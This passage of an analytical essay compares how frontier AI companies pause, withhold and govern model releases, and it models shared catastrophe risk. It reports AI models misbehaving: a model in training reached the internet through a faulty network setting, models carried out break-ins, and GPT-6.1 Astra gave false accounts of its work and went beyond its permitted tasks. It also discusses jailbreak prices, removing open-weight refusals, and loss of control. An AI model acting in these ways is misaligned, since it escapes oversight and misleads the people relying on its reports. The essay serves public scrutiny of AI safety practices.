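OpenAI also paused some of its own work several times in the summer and autumn. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the attack and early signs that Astra might reach the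 Critical level. OpenAI didn't restart its largest training run until 28 August, more than five weeks after it acknowledged its part in the attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had some influence here, since it calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. On 7 August OpenAI announced only that it "cannot rule out" that level for Astra, but it still paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A careful company should act this way, before it has proof that a model has reached that level. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

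A second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). In November the company described a central system, Control Room, that it says can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI also says its monitoring now suspends a run automatically when a model reaches the live internet. If the system works as described, it addresses California's complaint about how long OpenAI took to stop the September run.

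During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

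This is the strongest example on record of a company giving up a product because of its own test results, without a government order. The loss was limited, since OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and its customers missed only an upgrade. The decision also came while reporters, senators and foreign governments were asking about OpenAI's agents, so it is hard to know whether the company would have made it without that scrutiny.

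Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in August after break-ins by its own models. In November it postponed a new training run by six weeks, but said no incident had led to this delay. Meta also delayed a Muse model, and Mark Zuckerberg gave safety and security as the reasons.

OpenAI says that its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It proposes shared rules that would require every company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The complaint is plausible, and Tegmark would expect it. But OpenAI and Anthropic did stop work on their own, for between 11 days and six weeks. Competition evidently leaves room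 for pauses of a few weeks, and neither company has tried a much longer one alone.

### Why open weights can't be staged

A developer can't take any of these steps once it has published a model's weights. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in a day because every request went through its service. People who have downloaded a model run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask, block their accounts or switch the model off. The company's filters don't come with the download, and further training removes the refusals cheaply. Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model in 2023 for less than $200.

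Giving the weights to a trusted group first doesn't work well either, because one careless or dishonest recipient can leak them and nobody can undo the leak. In February 2023, Meta supplied the original LLaMA only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

Developers can still test a model before they release its weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman explained that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. The company then trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that the copy stayed below the High level, and released the original in August. This test suits an open model because it imitates what a malicious user would do after downloading it. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral haven't reported similar tests for their current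 flagship models.

### The case for publishing weights

Developers of open models argue mainly that these models give users control. A business or government that runs a model itself can keep its data private, adapt the model to its own work, and carry on if the supplier raises prices or changes its terms. For example, the June directive from Washington cut off Fable 5 customers around the world overnight, but it did not affect anyone running a Mistral or Qwen model on their own machines.

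They also argue that openness spreads power and improves scrutiny. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024, when Meta was still publishing its best models, that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer because many people could examine them. Independent researchers rely on open weights because they can't study the internals of Claude or ChatGPT. Companies can also have commercial reasons to release their models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly and that openness attracts talented staff. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains when more people build on its free models.

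The argument for releasing weights so that others can examine the model is weaker than the argument for withholding them to keep control. Examining a model can reveal a dangerous ability, but the developer can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

The danger of an open release also depends on what criminals can already get. FAR.AI found that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 was cheap. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would save a criminal a couple of hundred dollars and remove the risk that a company notices him. The harm would be real but modest, and would come mostly from the loss of monitoring. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would be much worse, because closed models at that level are either restricted or very hard to jailbreak.

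The Chinese security company 360 claimed in mid-2026 that it had built a tool as good at hacking as Mythos. The claim was about a tool rather than a model with published weights. But if an open-weight developer releases a model that capable, the head start that Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders will end that day. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral publish no risk tests for hacking, so outsiders might not learn that one of their models had reached that level until after its release.

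### Company, openness or danger

Release practice differs less by company than the ratings suggest. Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro on sale without a model card, then withheld Argon from the public eighteen months later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not those of Muse Spark. Over that period, these companies' leaders and stated values changed much less than their models did.

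At least among closed models, danger explains more about how a model is released, but only when the danger is hacking. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Argon all went first, in whole or in part, to a restricted group because of their hacking abilities. Meta and OpenAI had rated Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 high for biological risk, but relied on safeguards rather than on a short list of customers. One reason is probably that software defenders can use early access to repair flaws within weeks. Biologists can't repair weaknesses in the human immune system that way, so they gain much less from a staged release. Pressure from Washington also contributed, because it concerned hacking.

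Whether a developer releases a model's weights determines whether it can respond at all to dangers that emerge after release. So far, openness has gone together with being behind the frontier, so their effects on release decisions are hard to separate. The four main open-weight developers may publish freely because they believe in openness, or because their models haven't yet been dangerous enough to make them hesitate. OpenAI's postponement of its open-weight model in 2025 suggests that even a company used to closed releases becomes more cautious when it can't withdraw a model.

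Each company still decides how early it acts and how much it explains. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before any government order, and OpenAI and Google limited access to their models later. xAI released Grok 4.5 that summer with weak filters, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been using stronger defences for a year. These companies are roughly similar in size but differ in how much care they take, and their order in the ratings matches those differences.

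Release decisions may soon reveal less about any of these companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with debates at the two companies. They say that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are arguing over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Mills doesn't establish how many employees share their view. If the companies did stop releasing these models, customers would be safer from misuse, but the models would still be working inside the companies with access to their systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

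## Governance: who can stop a release, and what binds them

At Anthropic and OpenAI, only a handful of people have the authority to settle a dispute over whether to release a model. Developers differ in who those people are and in whether anyone outside management can overrule them.

| Developer | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who could overrule management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff | Chief executive and the officer | The board, and indirectly the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
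| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Alphabet's board, whose founders hold most of the votes |
| Meta | Internal review teams | Senior leaders | The board, though Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | "Risk owners" that it intends to name | Not described | Nobody described |
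| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Safety teams | Not described | Nobody described |

### Oversight bodies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks that the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, now holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Colleagues would find a founder hard to ignore, but he also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

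Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. In April 2026, the company gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its released models, and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It also promised the trust regular briefings. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the trust and the board must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

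Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't cancel a launch directly. It can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that takes much longer than a launch. The trust's original terms also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own safety leaders. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer process that requires a model to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work and again before release. In that process, OpenAI says only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

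The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a stronger power, because its board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. Delaware's attorney general insisted on this power before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. None of the other developers has described such a direct veto outside management. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, also co-founded Gray Swan, whose tracker rated an OpenAI model very unlikely to cheat on tasks, so there is good reason to want an independent group to repeat the result.

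Outsiders can't tell who could block a launch at Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Meta's board has little power of its own because Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

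xAI has the least to describe. In its August 2025 framework, it said it intended to make one person responsible for each main danger, but it named no committee or officer with the power to stop a launch. The institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The panel also found no clear governance structure at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and called their reliance on government guidance for highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

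An oversight body with formal powers may still lose a real conflict. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but a committee that tried to block an important model against the wishes of staff and investors might meet the same resistance. In the known cases of restraint, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, management itself agreed to stop.

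### What the pause pledges say now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that pausing was still an option where the policy didn't require it, writing that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing".

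On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the necessary judgments were "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic dropped the strict version of the policy just as complying with it was about to become burdensome, though this doesn't prove that it changed the policy to avoid the threshold.

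OpenAI once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported when the company changed the rule. Its framework now allows the release of a model rated High once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI also says it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, it has committed to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These terms may not last, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was preparing a new version of the framework.

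Google DeepMind presents some of the measures in its framework as recommendations to the whole industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce the model's critical risks. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise didn't cover a model that only matched a rival's dangerous model. Meta has since published a fuller framework.

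xAI's 2025 framework mentions temporarily shutting down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. That is an emergency measure for a system already in use, and gives nobody a rule for holding one back.

### How one company's rule depends on another's conduct

A company can reasonably consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model deprives customers of it and protects nobody. But this reasoning fails when several companies use it at once.

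Suppose a terrorist has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack if any poorly protected model is available, and almost none otherwise. Two companies each sell such a model. If either company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the other, so each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk. Together, they are responsible for nearly all of the 5% risk. Only a rule that applies to both companies, or an agreement between them, would remove that risk.

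OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but standards can still fall. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI can lower its safeguards to somewhat above that developer's level. A third company can then treat OpenAI's new level as the industry norm to justify lowering its own. All of them can end up less careful than before without any company behaving worse than its rivals.

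There is little sign so far that this has happened with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI kept strong safeguards while xAI was selling Grok 4.5 with weak ones. Fear of lawsuits, the US government's interest and the companies' own convictions may all have kept their standards up. The conditions seem to matter more for pausing, which delays a company as well as costing it money.

Amodei's proposal for limiting how fast AI improves itself gives a rough idea of that cost. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic waits 14 days, though he said it might lengthen its wait.

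To apply these rules, a company also needs to know what its rivals are doing. If it wrongly believes that a competitor has caught up, it may end a pause unnecessarily. Companies now keep their most advanced models in-house for months, so outsiders' benchmarks are a poor guide to who is ahead. The leading companies' offers to join a general pause all depend on verification for the same reason.

### Employees who object

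Employees often know about a problem before the board or the public. The AI Safety Index therefore looks at whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who spoke up.

OpenAI published its current policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. That May, it emerged that departing employees had to agree never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. Altman apologized, and the company released former staff from the agreements. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, though these were not tied to shares, and said it would not enforce them.

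Anthropic now has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A version made public in March 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. But weakening the scaling policy reduces what counts as a breach. For example, an employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused can't report a violation if the policy no longer requires a pause.

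In the best-known case at Meta, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her critical 2025 memoir at Meta's request. The book is about Facebook, not AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take the order as a warning about criticizing the company publicly. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in 2025 and said the company had told him to delete a post ranking its model below OpenAI's or lose his job. Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

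These cases show whether a company punishes people who criticize it. OpenAI's handling of its hacking tests in 2026 shows a different weakness, because two employees warned executives, who went ahead anyway. A good whistleblowing policy would have protected the employees but wouldn't have made anyone act on their warning. That requires someone who receives the warning and has the power to stop the work.

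### What the law adds

American states and the EU have begun to turn some voluntary promises into duties.

| Rules | Index companies covered | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta refused | Assess and limit severe risks, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
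| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect some whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same five | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably the same five | Annual outside audit | Audits from 2028 |
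| China's rules | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Security assessment before launch, mostly about unlawful content | In force |
| White House accord | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, plus Nvidia | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. It fines them for breaking their own frameworks or making misleading statements about those frameworks, but it doesn't set how safe a model must be. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These protections don't cover contractors, so they wouldn't apply to staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular.

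The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each responded to the new laws with a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California and the EU, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law. The new framework covers models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is a model getting around human oversight. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to sit beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group whose founder sits on the index's panel, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use.

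If California enforces the legal document rather than a company's better-known promises, the company could break those promises without risking a fine. Mowshowitz generally appreciates the companies' risk reports, but he writes in his essay on Amodei's proposals that he can't see how to specify a mandatory report that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to.

The EU's rules give regulators more power. The European Commission's AI Office can request information, judge whether a company's measures are adequate, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules also cover Mistral, which California's law may not. A company that signs the code commits to writing a safety framework, so Mistral has now promised one to a regulator as well as at the Seoul summit. Meta didn't sign the code, but it must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

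These laws will probably narrow the differences in what the American companies publish and report, mostly by bringing xAI and Meta closer to the leaders. They will do less to equalize how carefully the companies test models or how readily they stop a release. They will hardly affect the gap between those companies and the Chinese developers, whose government's rules address other dangers.

Federal law could change this in either direction. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. He also wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. But a draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked that autumn, would have overridden much state law. Calvin objected that it would also make it very hard for the government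 to block a dangerous model. Amodei responded by listing the company's costly decisions, including its support for SB 53 and the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see what a company's published documents don't show, and could tell rivals whether the company was keeping its word. That would be especially useful to companies that make their own restraint conditional on others'.

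Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content.

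These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still get worse terms than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. METR takes no payment but accepts free use of the companies' models.

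A METR study that began before the pledge gives a better idea of what access can achieve. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders could not have learned this from released models alone. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

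According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The argument has merit, because faster rivals would worsen the risks METR is worried about. But it also suits Anthropic, which has trade secrets to protect, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

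The study bears on Anthropic's rules. In April, the company clarified that its threshold for automated research refers to AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024. METR measured against a later period and didn't attribute the whole speed-up to AI, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed that line. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic still makes the official determination, and McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. But METR can now disagree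 in public with some knowledge of the evidence, which no outsider could do a year earlier.

There is much less evidence about the other companies. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents once, after the Hugging Face attack but before Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz credits the companies for letting evaluators in, but writes that they haven't given the full access they promised because they are protecting their intellectual property. Google, Meta and xAI agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord, which is not enforceable in court.

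## Are the differences large enough to be decisive?

Evaluators with the same access as employees can report how careful a company is. Whether that care is decisive also depends on how much danger would remain if every developer were equally careful, and on what rivals would do in the company's place. Nobody has measured either, so any calculation has to start from made-up probabilities.

### The risk that all developers share

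Suppose that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is

*R* = *c* + *o*.

Here *c* is the risk from problems that no company can yet solve, and *o* is the risk from the developer's own carelessness. (Adding them slightly overstates the total, which hardly matters while both are small.) Suppose *o* is 1% for a careful developer and 5% for a careless one. If *c* is 1%, their total risks are 2% and 6%, a ratio of 3. If *c* is 10%, the totals are 11% and 15%, a ratio of 1.4. The gap in carelessness is the same in both cases, but only the threefold difference is decisive in the weak sense.

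The gap is four percentage points in either case, which isn't small. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a four-point increase in its probability would mean more than 300 million additional expected deaths. A person can therefore care a great deal about who leads without thinking it is decisive.

A developer's identity is decisive in the strong sense only if the highest acceptable risk falls between the two totals. Someone who would accept 12% would let the careful developer proceed at 11% but stop the careless one at 15%, while someone who would accept only 5% would stop both. None of the companies that SaferAI rated has stated the highest risk it would accept.

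*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of loss of control, combines larger risks by adding hazards. A hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The paper cites an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the risk at 75% if AI races at full speed to far beyond human ability, which corresponds to *H* = ln 4, or about 1.386. If a careful developer adds a hazard of 0.01 and a less careful one adds 0.05, the risk becomes 75.2% or 76.2%. The careful developer lowers the risk by only one percentage point, because its care matters only in the quarter of cases where the common problems don't already cause the disaster.

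No rating measures the common part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, comes closest. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 kinds of risk they considered, and above 10% for five of them. The common part is roughly the risk that remains after sensible precautions, though the survey also covers risks, such as false information, that have little to do with losing control. The researchers report that the experts' judgments broadly match forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but agreement that loose can't distinguish a common part of 1% from one of 10%.

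Other estimates are even looser. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The second article quotes Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He expects that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment, but he doesn't name a company. No survey or forecast seems to give a separate probability of catastrophe for each developer, apart from personal guesses posted on forums.

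Even if everyone would suffer from an AI catastrophe, one developer could be ten times as likely as another to cause it. Some theoretical papers treat the risk as common only in the sense that everyone would suffer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that misaligned AI endangers everyone whoever develops it first, and the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) imposes the loss equally on all players.

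If MIRI is right, by contrast, it doesn't matter which developer leads. Its leaders add, in "Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?" on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even if current methods could produce a safe superintelligence, companies as careless as today's would almost inevitably get it wrong. On their view, a developer's own part of the risk is also large, even at Anthropic, but reducing it would achieve almost nothing.

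### Misuse follows the cheapest model

For misuse, FAR.AI's average prices for a universal jailbreak can be used instead of invented probabilities. An attacker who can use any of the four models FAR.AI tested can choose the one with the lowest price, currently Grok.

| Models raised to the level of Claude and GPT | Attacker's cheapest option |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Gemini only | $58 |
| Grok only | $278 |
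| Grok and Gemini | Above $14,000 |

If xAI acted alone, it would raise the attacker's cost by $220, too little to deter a serious attacker. If Google acted alone, it would not raise the cost at all. Together they would raise it at least 240-fold. Anthropic could double its spending on safeguards without changing any row of the table. xAI and Google would each pay the full cost of their own improvements and gain little while the other stayed weak, so a minimum standard for all developers is more promising than a better leader.

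More skilled attackers would find the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of Grok and Gemini with FAR.AI's five domains, Timm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random attacks and those an expert chose, though the expert's attacks succeeded far more often.

The table doesn't apply to biology, where the random attacks failed against all four models. It also leaves out open-weight models. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, people can probably remove the guardrails from all of them. Once a capable open-weight model is available, an attacker's easiest option is to remove its refusals, whatever xAI and Google do. Strong safeguards on closed models then protect only the abilities that open models lack.

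Those abilities may be few. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, reported that Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored 46.58 on F5's index of resistance to attack, about half the best model's score. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that the White House's voluntary review doesn't seem to cover open models.

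*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found open and closed models generally about equally safe, except in biology, where open models did notably worse. But that comparison covers many models, and an attacker can choose among them and needs only one capable model without working safeguards.

### Theft follows the least secure holder

A government that wants to steal a frontier model can try every company that has one, so the risk of theft depends on the least secure of them, much as the risk of misuse depends on the weakest safeguards. Google promises weaker protection than Anthropic does for a model that could help make weapons, but no outsider has published a comparison of how well the companies actually protect their models.

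Poor security also changes how much a lead matters. An online summary of a plan for a responsible AI company, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, describes a scenario in which American companies coordinate but secure their models poorly, and China advances mostly by copying what leaks. The leader can then slow down early and keep almost all of its lead, because China slows down too. By the same reasoning, the leader would gain little by speeding up. The argument for racing to stay ahead of China is therefore weaker when the companies making it have poor security.

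### Loss of control and the next developer in line

An attacker can choose the least protected model, but people can lose control of a dangerous AI system only if some developer builds one. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research describes two bad situations. In one, an irresponsible company is clearly ahead, and its carelessness accounts for most of the danger. In the other, many companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time, and he thinks it very likely that at least some will be careless about misalignment, however careful the others are.

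The gaps between developers now seem to be a matter of months. OpenAI was less than three months behind Anthropic in 2026, and Google less than six, judging by when each company first restricted a model that was unusually good at hacking. Release dates are imperfect evidence because companies hold models back for different lengths of time. But F5 Labs also found that the latest flagship models were close in capability in July, with average scores between about 38% and 53% on its tests.

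A careful leader that stopped altogether would therefore probably lose its lead within the year. Whether stopping would help depends on what it could do with the time. Suppose that the first very powerful system settles the outcome, that the risk common to all developers starts at 10%, and that each month of safety research lowers that risk by half a percentage point. These three assumptions are invented. The careful developer leads the careless one by six months, and their own practices add risks of 1% and 5% respectively.

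| What the leader does | Risk |
|---|---|
| Careless leader goes ahead at once | 15% |
| Careful leader goes ahead at once | 11% |
| Careful leader stops for good and shares its research | 12% |
| Careful leader spends six months on research, then goes ahead | 8% |

Care alone removes four points and the delay removes three more, so a careful company that leads but won't use its lead to delay gives up much of its advantage. Anthropic's six-week postponement in November 2026 was about half of a three-month lead.

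The answer depends on the assumption that each month of safety research lowers risk by half a point, and nobody knows the real figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls the protection gained from a month of research its central unknown. If research provides almost no protection, delay does almost no good and only a developer's care matters. If it provides a lot, even the risk common to all developers isn't really fixed, because a developer willing to wait can reduce it for everybody.

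The ai2040 roadmap makes a similar recommendation in much more detail. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose leaders will accept very costly delays. It recommends that the company pause when its models can take over AI research and safety work, use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and keep a little in reserve. Even so, the roadmap considers a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, and it expects real companies to act much less reasonably. That view is closer to the AI Futures Project's 75% than to a common part of 1% or 10%.

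They also consider having the leading company let its rivals overtake it. The company could then devote all its resources to safety research for whichever developer takes the lead, and giving up its own lead would show governments that its warnings were sincere. The authors warn that, although competitors might not adopt the research, this is a convenient belief for a leading company. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to the plan.

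All these figures assume that the careful company takes the careless one's place. In practice a company that joins the race usually adds one more developer. Keep the same invented risks and ignore delay. If the careless developer builds its system alone, the risk is 15%. If both build one and neither settles the outcome, it is 16%, since the common problems count once and both kinds of carelessness count. If the careful developer gets there first and its system protects everyone from the other's, it is 11%. When *q* is the chance that this happens, joining lowers the risk only if

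11*q* + 16(1 − *q*) < 15,

which means *q* has to be more than one in five.

That is a modest requirement, but competition can raise it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts them towards speed, which raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster once somebody builds it. If the careful company's entry pushed the careless one's own part from 5% to 7%, *q* would have to be more than three in seven. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is in effect a bet that *q* is high enough and that its presence doesn't make rivals much more careless. Amodei's Race to the Top is the hope that Anthropic's presence makes rivals more careful, in which case *q* could be lower.

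*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think *q* is low. Even if the first AGI is safe, dangerous misalignment may still arise in a later, more powerful system. Misuse that one set of companies prevents may still happen after the companies or the technology change. A careful leader would therefore have to stay ahead, or get others to be careful, for as long as dangerous systems are possible.

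Shlegeris is more interested in improving a careless company than in replacing it. He imagines that ten worried employees with about 3% of its computing power could substantially reduce the danger if they chose measures that were easy to implement and didn't get in colleagues' way. Careful companies that have fallen behind could do research that those employees could use. A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost no useful measures of that kind exist, and guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3% of the computing power. If Shlegeris is right, much of the risk that depends on the developer could be removed with little effort and without changing who leads.

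### Differences within one company

The calculations give each developer a single level of care, but models from the same company can behave very differently. Several groups have now run the same tests on many models. By late 2026, Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. F5 Labs regularly updates its index, most recently in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*.

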